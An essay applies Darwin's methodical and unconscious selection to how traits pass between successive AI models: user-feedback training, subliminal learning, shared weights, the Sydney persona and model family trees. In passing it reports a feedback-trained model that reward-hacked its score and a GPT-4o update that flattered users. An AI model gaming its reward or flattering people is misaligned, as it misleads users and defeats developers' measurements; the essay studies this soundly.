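# Methodical and Unconscious Selection in the Succession of AI Models

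## Darwin's two kinds of selection by breeders

Charles Darwin described two ways people change the animals and plants they keep, which he called methodical selection and unconscious selection. In methodical selection, breeders decide in advance what a breed should become and breed only the animals that bring it closer to that goal. In unconscious selection, breeders keep the animals they like best without intending to change the breed, but it changes over the generations anyway. Darwin used both ideas to prepare his readers for natural selection, in which nobody chooses.

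The same distinction applies to artificial intelligence. Companies often replace their AI models, and a successor usually differs from its predecessor in manner as well as ability. It may flatter users more, for example, or refuse fewer requests. Sometimes the developers planned the difference. In other cases it may have built up because people kept preferring, adopting and returning to models with that tendency. Outsiders often cannot tell which happened, and Darwin had much the same trouble with breeds whose early history nobody had recorded.

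### How Darwin defined the two kinds

Darwin describes methodical and unconscious selection in the first chapter of *The Origin of Species* (1859), on variation under domestication. In methodical selection, he writes, eminent breeders of his day had a distinct goal and tried to make a strain better than any other in the country. Unconscious selection "results from every one trying to possess and breed from the best individual animals".

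Nine years later, in a longer book on domestication, he made his wording more precise. Methodical selection is what a person does when systematically trying to modify a breed toward a predetermined standard. *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept* (Spengler, Tang and colleagues, 2025) quotes his sentence on unconscious selection, which results from people "preserving the most valued and destroying the less valued individuals" with no plan to change the breed. Natural selection is the third kind, in which the individuals that best fit their conditions of life generally survive and reproduce. It also acts on farm animals, sometimes against the owner's wishes.

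Breeders talked of selection long before Darwin. In *The concepts of "domestication" and "artificial selection"*, Alvarez Tostado Reyes, Juárez-Barrera and Bueno-Hernández (2026) trace a German term for artificial selection to Christian Carl André, who proposed it in 1812 among the sheep breeders of Moravia. Writers before Darwin assumed that selection worked only within the fixed limits of a species, so it could produce new breeds but not new species. Darwin introduced the distinction between methodical and unconscious selection, which he began to sketch in the 1840s.

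In both kinds of selection, the owner breeds from some animals and gets rid of the rest. Darwin says that the famous cattle breeders changed their herds "by this very same process, only carried on more methodically". The two kinds differ in what the owner intends and, as a result, in how fast the breed changes.

Darwin called selection "unconscious" when the breeder had no predetermined purpose to improve the breed, however carefully he chose his animals. A man who keeps pointers knows that he is choosing between dogs and hopes for puppies as good as their parents, but he has no wish to turn pointers into something else. Darwin admitted in 1868 that hoping for good offspring shades into wanting a better breed, and that only extreme cases can be clearly separated. Some critics thought "unconscious selection" was a contradiction in terms. Darwin answered with a remark by the biologist Thomas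 Huxley that the wind, which has no purpose, sifts grains of equal size from the gravel of the beach when it heaps up a sand dune.

### The pointer, the sheep, the pear and the fantail

Darwin's everyday example of unconscious selection is a man who keeps pointers. The man tries to get the best dogs he can and breeds from the best he has, with no wish or expectation of permanently altering the breed. Darwin had no doubt that this habit, continued for centuries, would modify any breed. The English pointer had itself changed greatly within a hundred years. Although the old Spanish pointer certainly came from Spain, a Mr Barrow told Darwin that he had seen no native dog there that resembled the English one. Darwin also reports the belief that crosses with foxhounds produced most of the change, which complicates the example, because somebody must have arranged those crosses for a reason. He still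 counts the change as unconscious because it was gradual and nobody intended it.

Robert Bakewell, an eighteenth-century breeder from central England, practised methodical selection. According to Alvarez Tostado Reyes and colleagues, he carefully chose vigorous, fertile animals and mated close relatives, which made the traits he wanted breed true. Darwin credits Bakewell and others like him with greatly modifying the forms and qualities of their cattle within their own lifetimes, whereas the pointer owners needed centuries. Sir John Sebright used to say that he could produce any given feather in pigeons in three years but needed six for the head and beak. In Saxony, men judged merino sheep as a trade. They set each animal on a table and studied it three times, months apart, marking and classing it each time, and only the very best were bred.

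Darwin thought Bakewell's sheep were an excellent illustration of unconscious selection. Two owners, Buckley and Burgess, each kept a flock bred purely from Bakewell's original stock. Darwin took the account from William Youatt, a leading writer on livestock, who reported that after more than fifty years nobody acquainted with the matter suspected either man of bringing in outside blood. The two flocks nevertheless looked like quite different varieties, though neither owner could have expected, or even wished, to produce two strains. Darwin later favoured the explanation that when one person decides over many years which animals live and which die, his individual turn of mind is almost bound to mark the stock, whether or not he means it to.

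Gardeners have been selecting pears since antiquity. Pliny's description suggests that the Romans grew very poor ones. Horticultural writers of Darwin's day marvelled at the skill of gardeners who had produced such splendid fruit from such bad material, but Darwin thought their method was simple. Gardeners grew the best variety they knew, sowed its seeds, and switched to a slightly better variety when one happened to appear, and their successors did the same. Darwin says the classical growers never thought about what fruit later people would eat, though those people owe it to them in some small degree. He adds that nobody would expect to raise a first-rate melting pear from the seed of a wild tree, because that quality had accumulated over a very long series of modest choices.

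Darwin treats the fantail pigeon as a mixed case. Most members of the pigeon family have twelve or fourteen tail feathers, but the fantail has thirty or even forty, and carries them so erect that in good birds the head and tail touch. Darwin thinks it is usually quite wrong to say that anyone was trying to make a fantail. The first bird in the line may have had only fourteen feathers, somewhat expanded. The man who chose it "never dreamed what the descendants of that pigeon would become" through selection that was partly unconscious and partly methodical. He wanted the next generation to resemble the bird he had chosen, but the breed eventually changed much further in the same direction.

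Darwin had little direct evidence for most of these histories because, he explains, slow change goes unnoticed unless somebody made measurements or careful drawings long ago for comparison. A breed that people value only slightly also has no distinct name, and almost nobody records its early stages. He therefore had to rely on old pigeon treatises, unimproved animals that survived in remote districts, and comparisons such as Youatt's. Methodical selection is better documented, in pedigrees and prize rules.

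### What a breeder can choose, and what a standard adds

One of the two main limits Darwin sets on breeders is that they can select only among variations that have already appeared. Nobody would try to make a fantail until he had seen a pigeon with a slightly odd tail, or a pouter until he had seen one with an unusually large crop. Large stocks help because useful variations appear only occasionally. Nurserymen, who raise plants in large numbers, were better than amateurs at finding new varieties. Sheep in parts of Yorkshire never improved, one observer thought, because poor people owned most of them in small lots. Attention also matters. Darwin argued that the strawberry had always varied but earlier growers had ignored the slight differences, in response to writers who thought it lucky that the plant began to vary just when gardeners began to watch it closely.

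The second limit is that a breeder can hardly select for anything he cannot see from outside, and he rarely cares about internal traits. Darwin uses this to explain why domestic breeds differ so much in outward form and so little in their internal organs. A determined breeder could get around this limit by testing a close relative. Darwin later quoted a poultry writer who advised buying two young brother cocks, serving one for dinner, and breeding from the other if the first tasted good.

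A breeder who keeps selecting for one visible trait will almost certainly change other parts without meaning to, whether he is methodical or careless. Darwin calls this the correlation of growth. For example, pigeons with short beaks have small feet, and hairless dogs have imperfect teeth.

A new breed begins when a few owners in one neighbourhood keep a slightly unusual animal. Its descendants spread among people nearby, who later give them a local name. Once people agree on what makes the new form valuable, Darwin says, unconscious selection will tend slowly to add to its characteristic features, whatever they are, at a pace that varies as the breed rises and falls in fashion. This agreement gives unconscious selection a steady direction but does not yet make it methodical, since each owner may still want only a fine specimen of the kind.

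Selection becomes methodical when the agreed points of a breed become a target and somebody judges each generation against it. At poultry shows, judges ordered that the comb of the Spanish cock should stand upright, and within four or five years all good birds had upright combs. They ordered beards for another breed, and at an exhibition in 1860 the birds in all fifty-seven pens had them. Judges could still order only traits that birds already produced now and then. A written standard also narrows what breeders will keep. Fanciers who had fixed the points of a breed rejected as faults many slight differences that an earlier owner might have prized, and they ignored features outside the list, such as the turbit's habit of slightly inflating the upper part of its gullet.

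### Why Darwin thought the unconscious kind more important

Darwin says that unconscious selection is more important for his purpose than the methodical selection of Bakewell and the prize breeders, even though their results were fast and well documented. At the end of the chapter he writes that selection works more quickly when people apply it methodically, and more slowly "but more efficiently" when they apply it unconsciously.

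Darwin wanted to make natural selection believable, but selection seems to need a selector. Burnett argues in *Savage selection* that Darwin addressed this by presenting a series of cases in which planning plays a smaller and smaller part. The series starts with Sebright, who said he could produce any given feather in pigeons in three years, and moves to the pointer owner, who chooses without a plan. Darwin then turns to peoples he supposed never to think about inheritance, who in a famine would feed their most useful dogs and let the others go, so that the useful dogs left more young. The last case is half-domesticated animals that find their own food for part of the year, so local conditions largely decide which of them thrive. By then the reader has accepted that selection can happen with very little foresight, and natural selection is the next step. After his first illustration of natural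 selection, in which swift prey leads to swifter wolves, Darwin turns at once to greyhounds that owners improved without intending to.

Burnett also shows that the order of the range, from most to least deliberate, follows a Victorian ranking of peoples by intelligence and social standing, and that Darwin's readers filled in the lower ranks from prejudice. That weakens the famine cases as evidence. The pointer and pear cases do not depend on the famine cases, and they are enough to show that a line can change in a consistent direction while everyone who shapes it has some other aim. They do not show that selection can happen without anyone choosing. For that, Darwin needed the separate argument that organisms produce more young than can survive and that some are better fitted to survive than others.

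A second reason has to do with crossing. In a later chapter of the *Origin*, which Burnett quotes, Darwin grants that free crossing will wholly stop the work of a methodical breeder, who must control every pairing. But when many owners share a "nearly common standard of perfection" and all try to breed from the best animals, unconscious selection slowly improves the whole stock despite much crossing with inferior animals. The methodical breeder's stock resembles a small, isolated population, while the animals of many owners with similar tastes resemble a large population spread over open land, which is how Darwin pictured much of nature.

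Alvarez Tostado Reyes and colleagues likewise place unconscious selection between methodical and natural selection in one continuous series. But they go further than Darwin's definition when they describe unconscious selection as a process that can run beyond human oversight and intervention. Darwin's pointer owner constantly intervenes by keeping the dogs he favours, and if nobody did this, the process would be natural selection.

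Alfred Russel Wallace, who reached the theory of natural selection independently, thought domestic breeds tell us nothing about varieties in the wild. His *On the Tendency of Varieties to depart indefinitely from the Original Type* (1858) responds to an argument that species are fixed. According to that argument, domestic varieties are unstable and tend to return to the parent form if people leave them alone, so wild varieties must do the same, and no species can change permanently. Wallace accepted that domestic breeds revert, but he called the assumption that wild varieties are like them in every respect "altogether false". In his view, a general principle in nature lets many wild varieties outlive the parent species and move ever further from it, and the same principle makes domestic animals return to the parent form.

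Darwin disputed the claim, which Wallace had left unchallenged, that domestic breeds revert when they run wild. He wrote that he had tried in vain to find the facts behind it. He agreed that if domestic varieties showed a strong tendency to lose their acquired characters while conditions stayed the same and large numbers crossed freely, nothing about species could be deduced from them. But he saw no evidence of such a tendency. Breeders had maintained cart-horses and racehorses, and long-horned and short-horned cattle, for a great many generations. He allowed that cabbages grown for generations in very poor soil might well return to the wild form, but their conditions of life would have changed too. The dispute is about what breeding can prove about wild species. It doesn't affect the distinction between the two kinds of breeder, since both work under domestication.

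### Change by chance

A line can also change when nobody prefers one variant over another and none survives better than the rest. Biologists call this random drift, or genetic drift when it concerns genes. Alvarez Tostado Reyes and colleagues list it among the processes in domestication that Darwin's analysis did not cover.

Suppose a farmer owns twenty ewes, ten with dark faces and ten with pale ones, and has to sell ten before winter. If he ignores face colour when choosing, the ten he keeps will split evenly between dark and pale only about one time in three. Otherwise the mix of colours in the flock shifts, and the lambs carry that shift into the next generation. Nothing pushes the next year's chance shift in the same direction. A farmer with even a slight liking for dark faces, however, would on average move the flock towards dark faces every winter, and that repeated push makes his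 choosing selection. In a flock of thousands, the chance effects of any one year nearly cancel out, but the preference still changes the flock.

Drift casts some doubt on Darwin's favourite example, the two flocks of sheep kept by Buckley and Burgess. Each flock must have begun with only some of Bakewell's animals, and fifty years of separate chance changes could have made the flocks differ even if neither owner's taste had any effect. Youatt's account rules out crossing with other breeds, but it gives no measure of what each owner preferred, so it can't separate the effects of selection from those of drift, and perhaps of differences in pasture.

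Garden plants give stronger evidence of selection. Varieties of cabbage differ greatly in their leaves, which people eat, but have very similar flowers. Varieties of heartsease, a garden flower, differ in their blooms and hardly at all in their leaves. This pattern recurs in one species after another, and chance alone is unlikely to concentrate the differences in the part that people value. The pattern does not show whether the growers were working toward a standard.

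### The wider sense of the term

Darwin used "unconscious selection" for cases in which people keep the individuals they value most without foreseeing the result. Later biologists extended the term to any unforeseen change that people cause in crops or livestock, even if they do not choose which individuals to keep. For example, a wild grass may evolve new traits simply because people sow it in tilled soil and harvest it with a certain tool.

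Kluyver, Jones and colleagues (2017) tested unconscious selection in the wide sense in *Unconscious selection drove seed enlargement in vegetable crops*. Domesticated wheat, rice and beans have bigger seeds than their wild ancestors, and many scholars had supposed that early farmers picked large seeds on purpose. Grain crops cannot settle the question, because people eat the seeds and farmers therefore had good reason to choose big ones. But people grow carrots for their roots and lettuce for its leaves. If vegetable seeds also grew larger under domestication, breeding for a bigger seed harvest cannot explain the change.

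The team compared seven vegetable crops with their closest wild relatives. Farmers grow beet, carrot, lettuce and parsnip from seed, and cassava, potato and sweet potato from tubers or cuttings. The domesticated samples were all landraces, which are traditional local varieties, to exclude the effects of modern commercial breeding. The team took most seed weights from seed bank records and weighed seeds themselves where the records fell short. Nearly all the vegetable seeds came from plants that the collections had regrown under common conditions, so differences in soil or weather between the original sites could not account for the result. The team used ten cereals and nine pulses, such as lentils and soybeans, as a baseline.

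In all seven vegetables the landrace seeds were heavier on average than the wild ones, ranging from 20 per cent to two and a half times heavier. The difference was statistically significant in all but beet and parsnip. Kluyver and colleagues added a cautious check that counts only the direction of each difference. If domestication had no effect, the landrace seeds would be heavier in all seven pairs with a probability of one half to the seventh power, or about 0.008. Including the opposite outcome, in which the wild seeds are heavier in all seven, doubles this to about 0.016, which is still small. The cereals and pulses ranged from 14 per cent heavier to 15.2 times heavier, and as a group they had changed significantly more than the vegetables.

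The tuber crops provide the most important evidence. A farmer who sows carrots might have favoured large seeds because they were easier to handle or looked healthier, and people in ancient Europe and Egypt may once have grown carrot and lettuce for their seeds. Such a preference could not affect potatoes that farmers replant from tubers. All three tuber crops showed a significant increase in seed size, though the potato only just did. There are two remaining explanations. Plants sometimes spring up in a plot from stray seed, and farmers let some of them join the crop, which would favour large seeds because they germinate faster and more reliably and their seedlings compete better. Alternatively, seeds may have grown larger because the plants did, since seed weight in potatoes is genetically correlated with tuber yield. We can't tell from the comparison which explanation is right, but it makes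 it likely that some of the enlargement in grain seeds was also unplanned. The additional enlargement in grain could be due to deliberate choice or the effects of harvesting.

By Darwin's definitions, neither explanation is unconscious selection of large seeds. The success of stray seedlings is natural selection, even though people made the field. Seed size that follows tuber size is a correlated trait, which changes because it tends to occur together with the trait people select. The farmer who keeps his best potatoes does select unconsciously in the narrow sense, but he is selecting tubers. Correlated traits can change just as easily under deliberate selection. Kluyver and colleagues mention evidence from animal domestication that coat colour and tail shape can change when people select for something else. Saying that a trait arose by unconscious selection may therefore mean that people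 kept favouring it, or only that nobody planned it, and the two claims need different evidence.

Archaeologists have moved toward the wide sense. Spengler and colleagues describe a shift, starting in about 2009, from accounts in which early farmers domesticated crops quickly and on purpose to accounts of slow, unplanned change in several places at once. Some scholars still defend deliberate breeding, and many hold that different species took different paths. After more than 150 years of argument over the same crops, researchers still disagree about how much the first farmers intended.

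### How developers make and replace an AI model

Developers of a large language model, the kind of AI behind chat assistants, first train a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, on a vast amount of text until it predicts well how a passage will continue. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant with a particular manner and particular limits. Developers show it examples of good answers and collect preference data, records of which of several answers people liked better. They can use these data, or users' behaviour, to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. They then adjust the assistant so that its answers score highly. Before release, they test the assistant's abilities and safety. They may also run an A/B test, in which they give different versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compare how the groups behave. After release, the company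 can track retention, the share of users who come back after a given time, along with ratings, complaints and sales. It usually releases a successor some months later and eventually withdraws the older version. A series of versions forms a model line when each takes weights, data or design from the one before.

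## How a choice among present models reaches the next one

A model's popularity affects later models only if there is a route of inheritance, a means by which a choice among present models affects the traits of the next one. For example, a company might run two chat models and find that most of its customers prefer the warmer one. If the company starts its next model from the other one's weights, and trains it on text and ratings that have nothing to do with the warmer model, the customers' preference doesn't affect the next model's manner. Judging why a model changed therefore starts with finding out what it took from its predecessor.

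### Lewontin's three conditions

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals differ, different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring tend to be alike in how much they contribute to later generations. *Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes his 1985 version, which calls the conditions variation, differential fitness and heredity. Heredity is easier to check in this version because it means that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals.

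Lewontin was writing about natural selection, but he didn't specify why some variants leave more offspring, so his conditions also apply when a breeder decides which animals mate. He also didn't specify how inheritance works, and wrote that a population would evolve whether offspring resembled their parents because of genes or culture. AI models can therefore meet his conditions without anything like genes.

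For models, variation means the differences between versions, such as rival products or the candidates in an A/B test. Differential reproduction means that some models supply more to later models than others do. A model that supplies nothing to later models has no offspring in this sense, however many users it has. Heredity means that, in the trait under discussion, later models resemble the ones they draw on.

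*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) separates change within one training run from choices among finished models. It compares training by gradient descent, which adjusts a model's weights a little at a time to reduce its errors, to the development of a single organism. It compares the choices that developers, consumers and regulators make about which models to use, ban or copy to the forces that determine which organisms survive and reproduce. A model that becomes more flattering halfway through its training has therefore developed, and selection occurs if the company then prefers it to a blunter model and builds the next one from it. The distinction is less firm than in animals, because developers can train a model toward scores that come from users' choices, and the paper counts gradient descent itself as a selection pressure.

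### User ratings and logs

Users' behaviour can influence the next model through post-training if the developer bases the reward model on how people rated answers, which emojis they reacted with, or whether they continued the conversation. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examined 28 documents from six chatbot developers and found that all six train on users' chats. OpenAI and Microsoft let users opt out, and until September 2025 Anthropic used chats only from people who had opted in. These policies show that users' chats can influence later models, but they don't show which traits have been passed on this way.

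A randomised trial in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) gives much better evidence. The developers trained a reward model to predict whether a user would leave a "Love" reaction. They gave randomly chosen users either the existing model or one of two new models, trained with a moderate or a heavy weight on that prediction. Love reactions rose by 9.7 per cent with the moderate model and by 28 per cent with the heavy one. The change was mainly in personality, and Love reactions rose most in conversations such as role-play and relationship support. The heavy version also showed reward hacking, meaning that it raised its score through tricks instead of better answers.

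Cursor, which makes a code editor, feeds users' choices into its next model unusually quickly. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. The company trains it on which suggestions people accept or reject, and reports that the resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the previous one, with an acceptance rate 28 per cent higher. Cursor says most other providers train on fixed datasets or pay people to rate answers, and release a new model only every few months. This is compatible with the privacy policies, since a fixed dataset can include old chats, but a given set of preference data may reflect the tastes of paid raters rather than users.

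Even a company that uses its logs may use only a small part of them. Meta's developers, who took a chatbot through fifteen versions, tried many user signals. According to *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), they kept only two for choosing training examples: the predicted chance that a user would continue the conversation and the predicted chance of a thumbs-up. Thumbs-up ratings also went into OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which turned out to flatter people.

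Along this route, people choose between answers or react to them one at a time, without having to compare whole models. A popular model still has an advantage because it gets more ratings, and they come from people who liked it enough to stay, while those who found it irritating and left stop rating it.

### New training from old weights

A developer can also start new training from the weights of a finished model. The successor then begins with everything the old model learned and loses only what the new training changes. This is easiest to see in a cheap method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the old weights and adds a correction to them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, write it as

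W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

where W₀ is a table of old weights, B and A are two much smaller tables that training fills in, and α sets the strength of the correction. The rank, r, limits how complicated the correction can be. If BA is zero, the new model is identical to the old one. Full fine-tuning lets training change every weight, but it also starts from W₀.

Whether an old tendency survives depends on the new training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this with models of 6.9 billion weights, trained from scratch on different mixtures of text about AI. One model was trained on the ordinary mixture, and another on the same mixture plus invented documents about AIs that behaved well. The researchers then asked each model to choose between an acceptable action and a harmful one in thousands of situations. Before post-training, the first model chose the harmful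 action 45 per cent of the time and the second 9 per cent. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the figures were 34 and 9 per cent.

A third model was trained on extra documents about badly behaved AIs and did worse than the ordinary one at first. After post-training it did better, perhaps because the bad behaviour had become easier for the training to target. So shared weights make a successor likely to keep a tendency, but don't guarantee it. A successor that starts from fresh weights inherits nothing this way, even if it keeps the product's name.

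### A predecessor's outputs

In distillation, a developer has one model, the teacher, write answers and trains another, the student, to imitate them. If the teacher opens every answer with praise, the student will probably learn to do the same. Removing the praise from the training text may not prevent this. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a teacher's trait from text unrelated to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning.

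van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment. They gave a teacher a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, saying that it loved a certain animal. They asked it to continue lists of numbers, threw out any reply that broke the required format, and trained a student on 10,000 of the rest. A control student learned from numbers that the same model had written without the instruction. When they asked both students for a favourite animal, the first named several of the target animals, including the panda, more often than the control did. A statistical test could barely tell the two sets of panda and control numbers apart.

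The effect varied greatly. In tests with politicians instead of animals, a student built on a model called Qwen mentioned Trump in about 78 per cent of its answers when its teacher favoured Trump, compared with about 0.06 per cent for a control student. But Qwen students whose teachers favoured elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. The effect was smaller in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, a European model.

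*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) states that teacher and student must also share a base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) paired teachers and students from different model families, Qwen and OLMo, and concluded that traits did not pass between them. After training on numbers from an OLMo teacher that favoured cats, Qwen students named cats 1.2 per cent of the time, down from 2.0 per cent. The largest rise in any of the six tests was just over one percentage point.

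Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect matters outside a narrow set of training choices. They found that it rose and then fell as they increased the rank of the LoRA correction, and disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the prompt. One student of a teacher that favoured wolves mentioned them in 50.4 per cent of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9 per cent with no system prompt, not far above the original 8.9 per cent. The repetition by van der Weijden and colleagues also used LoRA, so it does not address this objection. The first experiments included OpenAI models too, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether the objection applies to those results.

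An old model can also influence a new one by grading it. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, had student models write invented syllables or numbers and trained them only on scores from a judge model that favoured one animal. In 17 of the 46 set-ups they could analyse, the student's preferences moved detectably toward the judge's animal. The shifts were small, often a few per cent in the relative likelihood of two animals' names, and in several set-ups the animals the students actually named hardly changed. They detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family.

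Hidden transfer is therefore a weak explanation for a new trait in a commercial model unless the model and its teacher share a base and the developer's training method resembles the ones in these experiments. Visible habits in the teacher's text are the first thing to check.

### Public text about earlier models

Developers train new models on text from the web, which contains a great deal about old ones. Sydney was the codename of the chat mode in Microsoft's Bing search engine in early 2023, and the character people met there became famous for seeming very sincere and for its strange relationship to humans. Milička and Bednářová (2026), in *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, think the character arose more or less by accident, from an odd system prompt and probably from flaws in training and in how the software picked words. Within a few weeks, Microsoft changed the product so that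 users could no longer call the character up. By then its conversations had spread through social networks, blogs and newspapers, and from there entered the training data of later models.

Milička and Bednářová asked twelve models from five companies to write animal fables with no system prompt, with the original Bing prompt, or with only the words "You are Sydney". Newer models could play Sydney from those three words. In one fable, a 2025 Claude model repeated nearly identical phrases, as the original Sydney had, although the technical fault that probably caused the habit in 2023 was gone. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how common such repetition is. When the same model received the full Bing prompt, it said it was Claude, not Sydney, but still wrote the fable.

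So later models inherited the ability to imitate Sydney on request. The fables do not show that Sydney changed these models' default behaviour, which is what people usually judge when they assess a successor's manner. The case also shows that a model can influence its successors without being the one people value most. Sydney's conversations spread because they were startling, and other companies' models learned from them after Microsoft had removed the character.

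The experiment by Tice and colleagues shows that text about AI can affect default behaviour too. Removing most such text from the training data cut harmful choices from 45 to 31 per cent, while adding documents about badly behaved AIs raised them to 51 per cent. But the added documents described situations like those in the test, and they made no difference on questions without matching documents. The experiment also covered writing about AI in general, so it can't show how much one famous predecessor contributes.

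### Staff, specifications and revenue

Staff carry knowledge from one model to the next even when they start again with fresh weights and data. They may reuse a training method, a reward model, a set of tests or a specification, which is a written description of how the model should behave. Cursor uses much the same method to train two models with different jobs, Tab and Composer, on live user behaviour. Composer carries out longer programming tasks, and Cursor can produce a new version of it this way every five hours.

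Lewontin allowed for this kind of cultural inheritance. If customers liked an earlier model's short answers, staff may write brevity into the next model's specification, and the preference then reaches a model that shares no weights or ratings with the old one. The evidence is usually in internal documents, so outsiders can seldom check it.

Revenue affects the next model indirectly. It can determine which line of models continues, but the next model in that line inherits its traits by some other route. Customers who pay for a model because it codes well may therefore also preserve its chatty manner, as a correlated trait. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that consumers steer most of what an economy produces through ordinary purchases, usually without meaning to. This general argument about markets makes it plausible that sales determine which model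 lines survive, but applying it to a particular line would require evidence that the company moved money or staff because of sales.

### Copies made by outsiders

When a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can build successors to it. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used the links between 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, to draw family trees. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its eighteen children, five were fine-tuned models and thirteen were quantizations, which store the same weights less precisely to save computing power. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, had children of their own.

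Models in the same family were more alike than random pairs. But fine-tuned siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, which should not happen if each child changed at random. Outsiders were altering the same models in similar ways. About 15 per cent of children had a different licence from their parent, and 84 per cent of these changes followed a single order, broadly from restrictive commercial licences to permissive ones. Laufer and colleagues call such changes "drifts", but unlike random drift, they have a consistent direction.

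They suggest that market pressure or developers' habits may explain the direction. Shared tools could also explain some of the likeness between sibling models. About 30 per cent of derivative models had documentation containing a phrase such as "automatically generated", which software probably inserted without anyone choosing it. The comparison also relies on documentation and on labels such as licence, language and task, so it provides little evidence about whether related models share manners such as flattery.

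An outsider's copy of a model starts a new branch, and the original developer may take nothing back from it. The outsider can also stop building on the copied model. Cursor has relied on open weights from another developer, Moonshot, but *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor is now training new models from scratch. Those models could inherit Cursor's user data and methods but none of Moonshot's weights.

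### How models differ from animals

A model built on an earlier model's weights starts with what those weights learned, whereas a pointer dog's puppies don't inherit its training. A developer can therefore deliberately train a trait into one model and find it in several later versions that nobody trained to have it. The trait may have first appeared for one reason and persisted for another, so anyone judging how it was selected needs to specify which reason they mean.

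Unlike a puppy, which has two parents, a model may draw on many sources. Some models on Hugging Face are merges, which combine the weights of two or more parents, though these are much rarer than fine-tuned models. Hammond and colleagues note that developers can rewrite and recombine software components almost at will. A successor might take its weights from one model, its example answers from a second and its scores from a third. A trait it shares with the previous version therefore did not necessarily come from that version.

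Darwin's pointers had many owners, but an AI developer usually has only a few lines of models, so chance matters more, as it did in the flock of twenty ewes. Even the same training recipe can give different results. In the animal experiments, Nief and colleagues found that random choices made while generating the training data strongly affected whether the trait passed to the student. A single change from one version to the next is therefore poor evidence of steady influence from users, unless the developer compared several candidates or ran a trial.

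### What to check

For a particular trait in a particular successor, these questions identify the possible routes:

1. Which model's weights did the successor start from, if any?
2. Whose ratings or chats went into its training, and did they reward the trait?
3. Did an earlier model write its training examples or score its answers, and do the two share a base model?
4. Was there much public text about the earlier model before the developer collected the training data, and does the trait appear without a prompt that asks for it?
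5. Which specifications, reward models and methods did staff reuse?
6. Did sales or popularity change which line the company continued?
7. If outsiders made the successor, which published model did they start from, and what did they change?

A yes answer shows only that the trait could have passed by that route. The best further evidence comes from comparing the model with one that lacks the route but is otherwise the same, such as the existing model in the trial of Love reactions.

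A model can be widely used without affecting the next one. The most downloaded model in the Hugging Face study was Falconsai's detector of explicit images, but the model with the most children was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator. A website can download the detector and screen pictures on its own computers without sending any results back to the developer. If the developer then trained a new detector from fresh weights on newly labelled pictures, using the same design it would have chosen if nobody had downloaded the old one, even heavy use of the old detector would have had no effect on the new one.

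## Tests for telling the two kinds apart

Methodical and unconscious selection both begin with a choice about which variants will reproduce. Del Savio and Mameli (2020) argue in *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution* that the only difference is whether the person choosing intends to change later generations. So we can't tell which kind of selection took place from how carefully someone chose or how useful the result was.

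A laboratory that designs a trait into a successor model selects methodically, because it wants a specific change in the next model. Users who keep the model they like best select unconsciously, because they want a good assistant now and have no plans for its successors. If a laboratory measures what users like and trains the next model toward that measurement, its selection is methodical for the trait it measures but may still be unconscious for others.

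### Where the definition draws the line

People can have an aim and achieve nothing. Frederick William I of Prussia wanted a regiment of very tall soldiers, so he forced tall men to join it and tall women to marry them. Darwin treated this as methodical selection and repeated a claim that many tall men grew up in the villages where the couples lived. Del Savio and Mameli reply that the scheme was too small and brief to change the population. Similarly, a laboratory's announcement that its next model will flatter less is evidence of an aim, but somebody still has to check whether the model flatters less and whether the plan was the reason.

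People can also change a line without choosing among its members. House mice came to differ from their wild relatives because they lived beside permanent settlements, and nobody picked which mice would breed. Bakers and brewers changed yeasts for thousands of years before they knew yeasts existed. Neither case is selection by people in Darwin's sense, though later writers use "unconscious selection" more broadly.

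Prehistoric hunter-gatherers are harder to classify. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argues that they formed alliances to ridicule, expel or kill bullies, and that this made domineering tendencies rarer over the generations. Their dislike of bullies was steady enough to give the change a direction. But Del Savio and Mameli count this as neither methodical nor unconscious selection, because the hunter-gatherers weren't trying to improve their stock or, in general, to stop bullies from having children.

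By that standard, most users of AI models aren't selecting either. Someone who cancels a subscription because they find a model's answers preachy isn't trying to stop the developer from building on that model. Darwin used the term more broadly. He counted the saving of useful dogs in a famine as unconscious selection "in the strictest sense of the word", although the owners decide only which dogs to keep. Renewing or cancelling a subscription fits Darwin's usage as long as it affects which model the developer builds on.

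### Five questions to ask in order

The questions apply to one trait in one successor, once there is evidence of a route by which the trait could have passed.

1. Who chose between the variants?
2. Did they mean to change later models?
3. Did they set a standard before they knew the result?
4. Did the standard name this trait?
5. If it didn't, did anyone prefer the trait, or did price, default settings or bundling decide?

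Selection for a trait was methodical if someone set a standard that named the trait, then chose between variants in order to change later models. If people kept favouring the trait without such a standard, selection was unconscious. If nobody favoured it, the trait may have spread by chance, by natural selection, or because it tends to occur with something people did favour.

**Who chose.** Several groups may choose at different stages. Paid raters choose between answers, customers between products, and managers between candidates for release. Their aims can differ, so it helps to ask the other questions about each group separately. For example, if a manager withdraws a popular model because it costs too much to run, customers' liking for its manner does not decide the outcome.

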